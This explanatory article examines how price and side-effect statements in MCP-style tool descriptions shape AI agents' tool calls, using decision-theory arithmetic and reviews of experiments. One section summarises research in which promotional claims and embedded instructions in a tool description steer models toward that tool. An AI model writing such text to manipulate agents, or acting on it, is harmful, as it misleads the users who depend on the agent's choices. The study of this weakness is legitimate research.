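# How statements about cost in tool descriptions change what AI agents do

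## What a tool description tells an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. To let it do more than this, developers connect it to tools, which are actions it can request from outside software, such as searching the web or running a program's tests. An agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing such actions and reading their results.

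An agent learns about its tools mainly from text. Its prompt, which is everything the model receives before it writes, contains a tool description for each one that covers what the tool does, when to use it and, sometimes, what it costs or affects. The people who write these descriptions may get a price wrong, leave it out, or forget to update it when the real price changes. An agent that relies on the text may then skip a test it should have run or carry out an irreversible deletion. Specifications and vendors' manuals document how the text reaches the model, but they contain no experiments that measure how much a stated price changes what the model does.

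### How an agent uses a tool

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the prompt, runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Many harnesses get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets outside servers offer tools and their descriptions to agents. The protocol's own *Tools* page (2026) follows a small weather tool through the whole exchange.

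First, the harness requests a list of tools from the server. The list includes `get_weather`, with a sentence describing what it does and the one parameter it needs, a location. The harness copies this into the prompt along with the user's question. If the user asks about New York, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The harness passes the request to the server, which runs its code and returns "72°F, partly cloudy". The harness adds this result to the prompt, and the model then writes either another call or an answer.

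The model does not run any tools in this loop. Microsoft stresses in its guide for developers on its Azure cloud service that models can generate calls but that running them is the developer's job. The tool definitions reach the model as ordinary prompt text. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's programming interface builds a special system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the prompt) from the tool definitions, some settings and any system prompt the developer supplied. In a template that Anthropic published in 2025, the definitions come straight after the line "Here are the functions available in JSONSchema format", and the developer's own instructions follow them.

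A little notation makes plain what this arrangement leaves out. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, treat a tool as four things: a name *n*, documentation *d*, parameters *p* and the executable code *e*. Given a user's request *q* and *k* tools, the model draws its next stretch of text *s* from the distribution

P(*s* | *q*, (*n*₁, *d*₁, *p*₁), …, (*n*ₖ, *d*ₖ, *p*ₖ)).

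The code *e* does not appear in the prompt. The harness runs it only after the model has written a call, then appends both the call and the result *r* = *e*(arguments) to the prompt. Before its first call, then, the model has the tool's name, documentation and parameters, plus whatever it learned in training about tools that look similar.

### The parts of a definition

Here is a short but complete definition of such a tool. It follows the weather example of the Model Context Protocol, reworded and without the optional display title and icon:

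```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the present weather in one place.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "description": "A town or a postal code",
        "type": "string"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The input schema sets out the parameters, their types and which of them a call must include; each parameter can carry a small description of its own. The main description is free text. And here is the same definition with one sentence about cost and one about a side effect, meaning a change that an action makes beyond returning its result. (Both sentences are fictional.)

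```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Report the present weather in one place. Each call costs 2 US cents. Each call also saves the location to the account's search history.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "description": "A town or a postal code",
        "type": "string"
      }
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

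Only the text the model reads has changed. The server's code and the form of a valid call are the same. Either new sentence could be false and the definition would still be valid, because the protocol's formal rules cover things like whether the schema is well formed, while whoever writes the description is responsible for its accuracy.

The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, has optional labels for side effects but no standard field for a price, so a price normally goes in the description, as in the example. The maintainers plan their next version for 30 March 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog.

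Anthropic called a very detailed description the most important factor in how well a tool performs. It advised writing at least three or four sentences on what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each parameter means, and any important caveats. Cost is not listed separately, though a price would fit under caveats. The formal schema of the Model Context Protocol, however, makes the description optional, so a server can follow the standard and offer a tool with only a name and parameters.

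### What a description can say about cost

Money is the obvious cost, and there are at least four others. The sentences in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of cost | A sentence that would state it | Where the true cost shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Money per call | "Each search costs 1 cent." | The provider's bill |
| Waiting time | "A full test run takes about 12 minutes." | The harness's clock |
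| Tokens | "Results can run to 20,000 tokens." | The usage count for the request |
| A person's attention | "A colleague must approve every call." | The colleague's working day |
| Harm that is hard to undo | "Deletes the file; no backup exists." | The state of the outside system |

Providers measure and bill text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Anthropic, tool definitions, calls and results all consume tokens. Anthropic can also charge extra for tools that run on its servers, such as a fee for each web search. It adds no such charge for tools that run on the developer's machines, though the developer may well owe money to another company, such as a weather data provider.

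Tool descriptions are part of the prompt, so a statement about cost adds tokens to each request that includes it. Microsoft notes that function descriptions count against the model's token limit and towards the price of the request. Two sentences like those in the weather example come to about 20 tokens. That is negligible for one tool and one request, but if every tool had them, an agent with 100 tools that makes 50 requests during a task would send about 100,000 extra tokens, before any discount for repeated text. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes an option, available for its newer models, to keep rarely used definitions out of the prompt until they are needed. This saves tokens, but it is a drawback for anyone who relies on stated costs, because a price may not reach the model until the harness loads the definition that contains it.

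Tool calls can also take up a person's attention, which is easy to overlook because it isn't billed. The MCP specification recommends that a human should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that applications should ask for confirmation. Each request interrupts someone. Model Context Protocol (2026) observed in a March blog post that developers of autonomous agents treat confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxing, which confines the agent to an environment where it can do little damage. Organisations that deploy agents inside a business tend to want more information about risk, and can see the same approval step as a safeguard.

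Unlike the other four, harm that is hard to undo has no natural unit. A tool description can state cents, minutes and tokens as numbers, and can at least count approvals. But the harm from permanently losing a file depends on what was in it, and whoever wrote the description has usually never seen the file.

### Other places where costs appear

The tool description is only one place to state costs. A developer can write "searches are expensive, use them sparingly" in the system prompt, where it covers several tools at once. The description of a single parameter can also state a cost, for example when a longer forecast costs more than a short one. Some harnesses keep a running counter in the prompt, such as "14 of 50 cents spent", which shows the agent's spending so far and its budget, the total it may spend. A server may also add the charge for a call to the tool's result, or return an error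 because the account is empty.

The closest advice on this point in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) page on tools concerns a limit. Its example is a shopping-cart server whose baskets expire after 24 hours without activity. The page recommends stating this in the description of the tool that creates the baskets, "so the model can see it when deciding to create state". If the limit appears only in an error message, the model sees it after the basket has expired. Likewise, if a price appears only in the result of a call, the model sees it after the call has incurred the charge.

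These statements all end up in one prompt and can contradict each other. The description may list a price of 2 cents a call while the system prompt lists searches as free and the counter goes up by 5 with each call. The loop has no step that determines which is right.

### Stated cost, reading and true cost

The stated cost is the cost written in the prompt, and the true cost is what the action costs when the harness carries it out. The stated cost, the true cost and the model's interpretation of the wording can each differ from the others.

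The sentence "Each call costs 2 US cents" leaves open who pays, whether a failed call costs the same, and whether 2 cents is a lot for the task. One model might treat the cost as trivial, another might avoid the tool, and a third might produce the same output as it would without the sentence. A tester can't easily observe how a model interprets the sentence and has to infer it from the calls the model makes.

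Suppose the weather company raises its price to 5 cents and nobody edits the description. The cost is now understated, meaning that the stated cost is lower than the true one. A cost that the prompt omits also counts as understated. If the company instead cuts its price to half a cent, the cost in the unedited description is overstated. In both cases the model may read the description correctly and choose sensibly given a wrong number. The model can also misread an accurate description or give the cost the wrong weight. These two kinds of error can cancel out. An agent that exaggerates every price it reads might use a tool whose cost is understated about as often as it should, and its record of calls would look fine until somebody corrected the description.

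A tool's true cost can also vary from call to call. A test run may take 4 minutes on a quiet machine and 20 on a busy one. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a draft proposal to extend MCP, points out that with some tools the cost depends on the arguments. Its example is a tool that can both read and delete files. Because the tool's definition is static, it has to carry a warning that suits deletion, even when the agent is only making a harmless read. When the true cost varies, a single stated cost can be right on average but wrong for the call that the agent is about to make.

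### Why the model often cannot check

An agent usually cannot check a tool's description against its code because, as the notation above shows, the code is on a server and only the description is in the prompt. The description can also be out of date. MCP lets a server suggest how long a harness may reuse its copy of the tool list (five minutes in the specification's example), and if a price changes during that time, the prompt shows the old price until the harness fetches the list again.

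It would help if the agent could ask what a particular call will cost before making it. SamMorrowDrums proposes something similar, in which the harness would send the intended arguments to the server and get back a definition that fits them. The proposal mentions cost estimates as a later use but explicitly leaves them out of scope, and the July 2026 version of the MCP page on tools describes no such step. Any estimate from the server would still come from the party that wrote the description.

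The remaining option is to try the tool, which works better for learning some facts than others. Hallinan and colleagues studied tools whose documentation was missing or thin. They distinguish between tools that could be described accurately but haven't been, and tools such as search engines, whose behaviour even their makers cannot fully predict. In their method, an agent works through tasks with the poor descriptions, a second model reads the record of its calls and results and rewrites the descriptions, and the cycle repeats. This beat earlier ways of improving tool documentation by 18.6% on average. The three test environments (simple function calls, chess and web-style search) hide what the tools do and attach no price to them, so the result is evidence about how well a model can discover what a tool does, and only indirect evidence about cost.

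A tool's function is also easier to discover, because it shows in the results. In the weather example, the result contains a temperature and a description of the sky, but no charge, duration or mention of the search history. The bill goes to the account holder, perhaps weeks later, and the harness may record how long the call took without including it in the prompt. An agent could make the call a hundred times and still know about these things only from the original sentence.

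An agent can sometimes check a claim in a tool description. It may be able to look up a published price list, ask the user, or make one small call and read a counter afterwards. A small trial is a reasonable test of a claim about cents or seconds if the harness reports them. It is not a reasonable test of whether a deletion is reversible, because the trial destroys the file if the claim is false.

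## Working out what a stated cost should change

To judge whether a price in a tool description misled an agent, a tester must know what the agent should have done at that price. Decision theory gives a short rule for this, which testers can also use to calculate the harm from a wrong price in dollars. Most of what follows is arithmetic, and none of the experiments discussed compares a true price with a false one.

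### The rule

The gain from a call, *G*, is how much better the task turns out with the tool than without it, before subtracting the cost of the call, *c*. The agent should make the call when *G* is greater than *c* and skip it otherwise. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images, treats the choice as a value-of-information problem, an idea it credits to Howard (1966). Outside evidence is worth seeking only if the expected improvement in the final result exceeds its cost.

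Suppose a right answer is worth $10 to the user and a wrong one is worth nothing. The agent has a 70% chance of being right on its own and a 90% chance after a web search. The expected value is $7 without the search and $9 with it, so *G* is $2. If the search costs $0.50, searching leaves the user $1.50 better off on average.

The same condition can be written in probabilities, as Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, do. The agent should call the tool if and only if

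P(right with tool) − P(right without) > (λ / *R*) × (*C*tool − *C*none).

Here *R* is the reward for a right answer, the two *C* terms are the costs of answering with and without the tool, and λ converts units of cost into units of reward. When reward and cost are both in dollars, λ is 1, and the example becomes 0.20 > 0.50/10. To be worth using, a $0.50 search therefore has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points, and a $3 search by more than 30.

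The right-hand side contains a difference in costs because answering without the tool also costs money. If a $0.50 search saves the agent $0.20 of reasoning tokens, its extra cost is $0.30. The extra cost can also be higher than the stated price. In their survey *Toward Efficient Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write an agent's total cost as a sum of terms for tokens, tools, memory and retries. A price per call in a tool description normally covers only the tool term.

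The left-hand side has an upper limit. An agent that is already right 70% of the time can improve by at most 30 points, so no search is worth more than $3 on this task, however good the search engine. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *To Call or Not to Call* that the gain from a tool cannot exceed the need for one, meaning how far the agent falls short without help. An agent can therefore sometimes rule out a costly tool from its own chance of success alone, whereas estimating the gain also requires predicting what the tool will return.

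### Spending a limited number of calls

A budget changes the rule, because a call used on one task is no longer available for another task where it might help more. According to Wu and colleagues, the best plan with *K* calls is to use them on the tasks with the *K* largest positive gains. The gain under a budget is then the sum of the gains on those tasks.

For example, an agent might receive five tasks in order, with gains from calling a tool of $0.30, $1.20, $4.00, −$0.50 and $2.00. (A negative gain means that the tool makes the answer worse.) The user has already paid for two calls. The best plan is to use them on the third and fifth tasks, for a total gain of $6. An agent that calls the tool whenever the gain is positive uses both calls on the first two tasks, for a total gain of $1.50.

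The budget here acts like a price. An agent that treated each call as costing $1.50 would pick the right two tasks, even though no one charges that amount. Economists call this a shadow price. An agent that gets its tasks one at a time has to guess the shadow price, because it depends on tasks the agent hasn't seen yet. If calls also cost real money, the agent should skip any task whose gain is less than the charge, even if that leaves part of the budget unused.

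A wrong price does its damage here by misleading the agent about how many calls it has. Suppose the budget is $1, the description states a price of $0.25, and the true price is $0.50. The agent plans for four calls, which would be enough for every task with a positive gain. It starts at the top of the list and runs out of money after the second task, just before the one worth $4. It again collects $1.50, when two well-placed calls would have brought in $6. (These totals are before the $1 charge, which is the same in both cases.)

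### What one wrong price costs

Let *s* be the stated cost. If there is no budget, an agent that believes the description and follows the rule calls the tool when *G* > *s*, but the best decision depends on whether *G* > *c*. The table applies this to the search with a gain of $2.

| True cost | Stated cost | What the agent does | Best decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | Calls | Call | $0 |
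| $0.50 | $1.50 | Calls | Call | $0 |
| $0.50 | $3.00 | Skips | Call | $1.50 |
| $3.00 | $0.50 | Calls | Skip | $1.00 |
| $3.00 | $9.00 | Skips | Skip | $0 |
| $1.90 | $2.10 | Skips | Call | $0.10 |

A wrong price does harm only when the stated and true costs lie on opposite sides of *G*. The loss is then the difference between *G* and *c*. In the third row the agent forgoes a net benefit of $1.50, and in the fourth it pays $3 for something worth $2.

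The size of the error in a stated price doesn't reliably predict the harm it does. The fifth row has the largest error in the table, $6, and the user loses nothing. In the last row, an error of 20 cents reverses the agent's decision, but the user loses only 10 cents because the call was barely worth making. A change in the call rate (the share of runs in which the agent uses the tool) therefore doesn't show how much harm a false price has done. An unchanged call rate doesn't show that the agent ignored the price either, since raising the stated cost from $0.50 to $1.50 shouldn't change the agent's decision here.

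### The average loss over many tasks

A tool description usually serves many tasks with different gains. Suppose the gains are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *M*, and that *s* and *c* both lie in that range. If the cost is overstated, the agent wrongly skips every task with a gain between *c* and *s*, and loses *g* − *c* on a task with gain *g*. The average loss per task is

(1/*M*) ∫ (*g* − *c*) d*g*, taken from *c* to *s*, which equals (*s* − *c*)² / (2*M*).

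Understating the cost gives the same formula, because the agent then wrongly calls the tool on every task whose gain *g* is between *s* and *c*, and loses *c* − *g* each time.

With *M* = $4, *c* = $0.50 and *s* = $3, the average loss is 6.25/8, or about $0.78 a task. The wrong price changes the decision on 62.5% of the tasks, and the average loss on those is $1.25. With a true price, the tool would have been worth about $1.53 a task after paying for it, so the false price removes roughly half of its value. The loss grows with the square of the error, so small errors lose very little. Stating $0.75 instead of $0.50 loses less than a cent a task.

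Weather forecasters judge probability forecasts by a measure of the same form, the Brier score, which is the forecast's average squared error. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain it as the average regret of someone who acts on the forecast, when the ratio between the costs of the two possible mistakes is equally likely to take any value. (The constant factor depends on how one scales the costs.) The forecast plays the role of the stated price. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) generalizes this by giving some thresholds for acting more weight than others, which produces other scores. The logarithmic score, for instance, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

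The even spread of gains is thus an assumption. The false price of $3 would do no harm if every task gained either less than $0.50 or more than $3, but it would do harm every time if every gain lay between the two. Critics of the Brier score object that it averages over cost ratios no doctor would consider, and Flores and colleagues answer with versions that average only over a plausible range. Someone who checks tool prices can similarly use the gains that occur in their own tasks.

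Outside the range from 0 to *M*, overstating and understating the cost are no longer symmetrical errors. At worst, an overstated cost stops the agent from ever using the tool, which in this example forfeits $1.53 a task. The loss from an understated cost has no such limit. If the true cost were $20 and the description stated $0.50, the agent would call the tool on seven tasks in eight and lose about $15.50 a task on average. True costs that far above the gain are unusual for a web search but possible for a tool that can delete things.

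### Estimating the gain

All of this treats *G* as known, but in practice the agent has to estimate it before the call and can't be sure of it even afterwards. As *ToolGate* points out, a single run shows how the task went either with the call or without it, not both. A tester can run the same task both ways, as Wu and colleagues do, but in the $10 example a single pair of runs shows a gain of $10, $0 or −$10. Estimating the average gain of $2 takes many runs.

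A wrong estimate can lose as much money as a wrong price. Suppose the agent puts its chance of being right without the search at 40%, when it is really 70%, and assumes that the search always produces the right answer. It then estimates the gain at $6. If the search costs $3 and the description says so, the agent makes the call and loses $1. With a good estimate and an understated price, it would have made the same call and lost the same amount, so the record of calls looks the same in both cases.

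Zeng and colleagues argue that models do inflate the gain in this way, by underrating what they know and overrating their tools. They gave models mathematics problems and a tool for running Python code, with no price in the prompt, and sorted the problems by how often each model solved them unaided. For six leading commercial models, access to the tool lowered average accuracy on the easier problems from 93.2% to 86.4% and raised it on the harder ones from 16.4% to 46.0%. Yet the models made almost as many calls on the easier problems (0.53 per problem) as on the harder ones (0.58). Some of the contrast in accuracy may be an artefact, because problems that a model solved by luck would land in the easier group, but that would not explain why the number of calls differed so little.

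It is less clear that a mistaken belief causes this. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, which would make tools look less useful, and that the models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. Zeng and colleagues infer what a model believes partly from how often it calls tools, but a model might call them out of habit. The central question of *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) is whether models lack the information to decide or fail to act on information they have, and its title supports the second view. Wu and colleagues also find a mismatch between models' judgements and the measured benefit of calls.

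Training may explain such a habit. If the training reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, λ in the formula above is zero and the cost term drops out. The model then does best by calling the tool whenever it helps at all, even if the call raises the chance of a right answer by only a hundredth of a percentage point. When Zeng and colleagues subtracted 0.05 per call from the reward for a right answer, a model with 7 billion parameters made 66.7% fewer calls and its accuracy fell by about one point. That penalty was part of the training reward, though, and a cost stated in the prompt may not have the same effect.

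*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that agents need these estimates. It gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can open a box to check it, which shrinks the eventual prize by a stated factor, or commit to a box without checking. When the prompt gave this factor but not the probability that each box holds the prize, the model followed the best policy in 23% of cases. Adding the probabilities raised this to 94%. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, since nobody could work out the best policy without the probabilities, but it shows that a correct stated cost is of little use on its own. The model also needed to reason, since it scored 20% with the same probabilities and its reasoning switched off.

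Real questions don't come with stated probabilities. In a second experiment, on factual questions with an optional search, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected its answer using past results. Giving the model this corrected estimate raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293. The costs in these experiments are also shares of the reward, whereas a tool description would normally state dollars. In the worked example, a search is worth making if it reduces the prize by no more than about 22%, because a 90% chance of the reduced prize is then worth at least as much as a 70% chance of the full one.

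### Finding a common unit

The rule compares a gain with a cost, so both have to be in the same unit. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express everything in dollars, including each error, each second of delay and each refusal to answer. They define these prices by indifference, so the price of an error is the smallest sum the organisation deploying the model would accept in exchange for one. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) suggests a similar calculation for tools, which adds the direct charge to a money value for the time the tool takes.

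The dollar value of a minute can by itself determine whether an agent should use a tool. For example, a test run might cost 2 cents and take 12 minutes, on a task where the gain is $2. If a colleague is waiting and a minute is worth $1, the total cost is $12.02 and the agent should skip the run. If it runs overnight and a minute is worth a cent, the total is $0.14 and the agent should go ahead. An accurate description of the price and running time may therefore not settle the choice, because the value of a minute depends on the user's situation.

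A description that only calls the tool "expensive" gives the agent even less information. If the description gives a price of $3 per call, the agent can work out that a call is worth making on a $10 task only if it adds more than 30 percentage points to the chance of success, and on a $10,000 task only if it adds more than 0.03 percentage points. With "expensive", the agent has to guess the price. In the worked example, the search is worth running if the word means $0.50 but not if it means $3. The word can still help an agent choose the cheaper of two tools that would do equally well, since that takes only a ranking.

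It also matters who pays. Suppose the search is worth $2 to the user but costs the company that runs the agent $3. An agent that considers only the user's interests should run the search, and one that considers everybody's should skip it. The rule doesn't specify whose interests count. Zellinger and Thomson settle this by defining prices as what the deploying organisation would pay.

### Side effects that cannot be undone

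The natural way to include a side effect in the rule is to multiply its probability by its cost. If a clean-up tool has a 1% chance of deleting a file that would cost $500 to recreate, each call has an expected harm of $5 on top of its price. An agent that would gain $2 from the call should not make it. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected harm is $0.50, and the same call is worth making if it is free.

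Zellinger and Thomson do this calculation for a wrong medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average payout in a malpractice suit and estimate from published rates that about 1 in 1,500 diagnostic errors leads to one. Multiplying the two gives $333, although they also describe the estimate as "about $1,000". The size of the estimated harm depends on whose costs are counted. This calculation counts only what the hospital pays out, so an error that harms a patient who never sues adds nothing to it.

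When a harm is rare and severe, its probability is the least reliable part of the estimate. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $100,000 adds $1 to the expected cost of a call, and a 1 in 10,000 chance adds $10. If the call gains $2, it is worth making at the lower probability but not at the higher one. Telling the two probabilities apart by experience would require watching tens of thousands of calls, which people who write tool descriptions have rarely done.

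Multiplying harm by its probability also relies on losses averaging out over many calls. Suppose a small firm's only database is worth $1 million and each call has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it. The expected harm is $1 per call, so under the rule any call that gains $2 is worth making. After 100,000 such calls, the firm would have gained up to $200,000 but run a nearly 10% risk of losing the database. Its owner may reasonably refuse that risk, because the firm might not survive the loss long enough for later gains to make up for it.

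An owner would not accept any sum of money for some losses, such as the loss of the only photographs of someone who has died, so no price would leave the owner indifferent. Even when such a price exists, an expected gain that exceeds it doesn't give the agent the right to risk somebody else's property. Requiring permission suits these cases better than stating a price. The harness can block the deletion until the owner agrees to it, however large the agent estimates the gain to be.

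## Separating the effect of a cost from the effect of its wording

Suppose a tester adds "Each call costs 50 cents" to the description of a search tool, and the call rate falls from 80% to 61%. The agent may have compared 50 cents with the gain from each search and skipped the searches that weren't worth it, or it may have taken any mention of cost as a hint to avoid the tool. It's also possible that any extra sentence in that place might have lowered the rate as much. To distinguish these explanations, the tester has to change the sentence in ways that matter under one of them but not the others.

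The experiments below vary the wording of descriptions and instructions, compare a model's judgement with its action, or change how a model is trained. None of them gives the agent a price. They show how much wording alone can change what an agent does, and a tester has to rule out that effect before attributing a change in behavior to a price.

### Four routes from a sentence to a choice

An agent can treat a stated cost as a quantity to weigh against the gain from a call. In that case, a price of 50 cents should prevent only the calls that gain less than 50 cents. The agent should still make a search that gains $2, but not if the price goes up to $3.

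A statement about cost can also act as an instruction. People rarely mention a price to someone who needn't care about it, so a model trained on human text may treat "each call costs 50 cents" as "avoid this". That interpretation is even more natural for "this tool is expensive", which gives no number to weigh. The agent would then call the tool less on every kind of task, even when a search is worth many times its price, and changing the stated price would have little effect.

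A cost sentence can also make one tool stand out from the others in the list. It could even raise the call rate if a tool with a price looks more like a real commercial service. The effect should be strongest when the agent chooses between similar tools.

Finally, the sentence changes the form of the prompt. It makes the description longer, pushes later text further down and may alter the format. If only these changes affect the agent's behavior, a sentence about anything else would have the same effect.

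The table sets out what each route predicts when the tester changes the sentence.

| Change | Agent weighs the cost | Agent reads an instruction | Tool stands out | Only form matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the price from 50 cents to $3 | Calls fall on tasks with gains between the two | Little change | Little change | No change |
| Write "$0.50" for "50 cents" | No change | No change | No change | Small change at most |
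| State a price of 0 cents | Calls do not fall, and may rise | Fall may remain | Effect remains | Effect remains |
| Use a neutral sentence of equal length | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect may remain | Effect remains |
| Move the cost sentence to the system prompt | No change | Little change | Effect weakens | Effect may change |

Each control has a weakness. Stating a price of zero may raise the call rate above the rate with no cost sentence, if the model otherwise acts as though calls cost something. "Free" is a poor substitute for "0 cents" because it is also an advertising word. Changing the unit works between cents and dollars but not between money and minutes, since the value of a minute depends on the user's situation. A cost sentence in the system prompt must include the tool's name, or it will apply to the other tools as well.

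A neutral sentence added to only one tool can't separate the last two routes, because it makes that tool stand out and also lengthens the prompt. Adding the sentence to every tool in the list separates them, because it lengthens the prompt without making any one tool stand out.

As an invented example, the controls might divide the fall from 80% to 61% like this. The call rate is 74% with a neutral sentence, 63% with a price of zero, 61% with a price of 50 cents and 59% with a price of $3. Of the 19 points, 6 come from adding any sentence, 11 from mentioning cost, and 2 from setting the price at 50 cents instead of zero. This agent is mostly treating the mention of cost as an instruction to call the tool less, whatever the price. The division assumes that the effects are additive, which they may not be.

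As another control, the tester can leave the tool description and its 50-cent price unchanged and lower the value of a right answer, say from $10 to $1. A search that adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success is then worth 20 cents instead of $2, so an agent that weighs the cost should stop making it, while an agent that reads the price as an instruction has no reason to change.

### What wording does when two tools are identical

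Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration that wording alone can decide a choice, in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, a preprint later published as *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs Are Unreliable*. They used a standard benchmark in which one tool is enough to answer each request, and gave the model two copies of that tool. The copies had the same function and parameters, and their names differed only by a final 1 or 2. One copy kept the original description and the other had an edited one.

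The order of the copies strongly affects which one a model uses. When both descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first in 76.7% and never the second. The researchers therefore ran every case in both orders. A tester who compares two tools with different prices also needs to run both orders, or the effect of order may look like a response to price.

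The table gives results for four of the ten models. The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases in which the model correctly used the edited copy, and the second is the percentage in which it correctly used the original. The two can add up to more than 100 because a model may use both.

| Edit | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | ToolACE-2-8B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective, with an instruction to call | 87.5 / 10.6 | 83.5 / 4.4 | 65.1 / 18.9 | 87.2 / 0.0 |
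| "This function is actively maintained." | 87.7 / 20.6 | 68.5 / 19.2 | 41.3 / 40.5 | 83.8 / 1.7 |
| Example of use | 50.4 / 40.6 | 57.3 / 29.5 | 50.0 / 29.0 | 50.5 / 33.7 |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 61.6 / 48.0 | 45.4 / 42.6 | 41.4 / 41.6 | 76.0 / 8.8 |
| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 64.7 / 51.4 | 45.0 / 43.0 | 40.7 / 41.3 | 58.8 / 27.3 |
| Longer rewrite | 55.9 / 37.8 | 47.9 / 38.6 | 45.8 / 39.2 | 45.6 / 38.6 |
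| Professional tone | 52.1 / 48.4 | 44.8 / 43.1 | 41.3 / 40.6 | 45.1 / 40.7 |

Changing the tone of a description had little effect in any of the four models. Adding a translation or shortening the description also had little effect in the two models on which the researchers tried these changes. By contrast, o4-mini, the only one of the ten models built for step-by-step reasoning, almost always chose a tool when its description claimed that it was the most effective, claimed that it was maintained, or mentioned OpenAI.

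The strongest edit combines a claim with an instruction, and Faghih and colleagues also tested each part separately on a smaller set of cases. When the description said only that the function "should be called whenever possible", GPT-4.1 used the edited copy 3.0 times as often as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 2.0 times as often. With only the claim that the function was the most effective, the ratios were 4.4 and 3.2, and with both parts they were 7.5 and 7.8. So an explicit instruction in a tool description changes what these models choose, which makes it plausible that an implied one would too.

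Their popularity claims come close to testing whether agents respond to the size of a number. With GPT-4.1, the copy of a tool edited to say "Trusted by over 10,000 users worldwide" was used 1.25 times as much as the original. The ratio was 1.29 for 100,000 users and 1.27 for 10 million, so a thousandfold increase made no visible difference. A user count isn't a price, and 10,000 users may already be enough to settle any doubt about a tool. Still, if prices of 1 cent, 10 cents and $10 produced the same pattern, it would be hard to argue that the agent was weighing the cost.

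These results also make it harder to find a neutral sentence. Even a plain sentence like "This function is maintained" can promote a tool. GPT-4.1 used the copy with that sentence 4.8 times as often as the original, while Qwen2.5-7B used it 1.04 times as often. If a tester used the sentence as the control for a price, it would be nearly neutral on Qwen2.5-7B, but on GPT-4.1 its promotional effect would distort the comparison. It is safer to try several candidates on the model being tested and keep those that don't affect its choice of tool when no price is present.

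When two tools are identical, a very small influence can decide the choice every time, so a ratio of 8 to 1 doesn't show that the same sentence would make an agent pick a tool that costs 50 cents more. Likewise, an edit that doesn't affect the choice between identical tools, such as a translation, is unlikely to matter much when the tools differ. The user also lost little here, since both copies do the same job. GPT-4.1 used at least one copy correctly in 78.9% of cases with the strongest edit, compared with 81.0% with two identical descriptions.

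### Rewriting a whole description

In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied whole descriptions and tested them on one model, gpt-4o-mini, with ten kinds of MCP server. A language model wrote several descriptions for the same code, each good or poor in one respect. The researchers replaced the tools' names with random identifiers and started a new session for every request, so neither names nor earlier choices could influence the result.

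Clearly describing what the tool does and when to use it raised how often the model selected it from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%, completeness from 8.4% to 14.3%, and conciseness only from 9.1% to 10.6%. Completeness added 3.6 points when the request was as brief as "Read file" and 8.3 points when the request included the path and the purpose.

The model never sees the code, so accurate descriptions must have raised the rate through something visible in the text. For example, a poor description may have clashed with the parameter list, or an accurate one may have been more specific. The experiment is therefore not evidence that models can tell a true price from a false one.

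The complete descriptions included a statement of the tool's side effects, and agents called tools with fuller descriptions more often. If a warning can make a tool look better documented and so more attractive, a cost sentence might do the same, as we'd expect if it makes the tool stand out. But the complete descriptions also covered parameters and return values, so we can't tell how much the statement of side effects contributed.

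In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues took ten groups of five real servers, with each group's servers doing the same job, and rewrote one description in each group. The model selected the rewritten server 72% of the time on average (65% to 81% across groups). They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, but the same server's rate before the rewrite would be a better baseline, because models favour some positions and wordings anyway. They acknowledge that length could explain part of the advantage, and report that they controlled for it by keeping the rewritten descriptions close to the originals in tokens. However, every rewrite still changed several kinds of content at once, whereas a test of a cost sentence can change only one.

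### What wording does when the choice is whether to call

In these contests the agent was usually going to call some tool. A price more often bears on whether the agent calls a tool at all. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how that decision depends on wording. One of its tasks has 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules, such as how many atoms other than hydrogen a compound contains. The model can write a line that calls a program, which returns the right value.

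The task suits the purpose because the best decision is hardly in doubt. Models that called a tool answered correctly in 97% to 100% of runs, while the same models got between 46% and 57% right when they reasoned without tools. The calls had no price. An agent that followed the rule of comparing gain with cost would call practically every time. Three models saw the same tools under three differently worded descriptions, with these call rates:

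| Model | Original description | Second description | Third description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 97% | 88% |
| Phi-4 | 50% | 94% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 100% | 98% |

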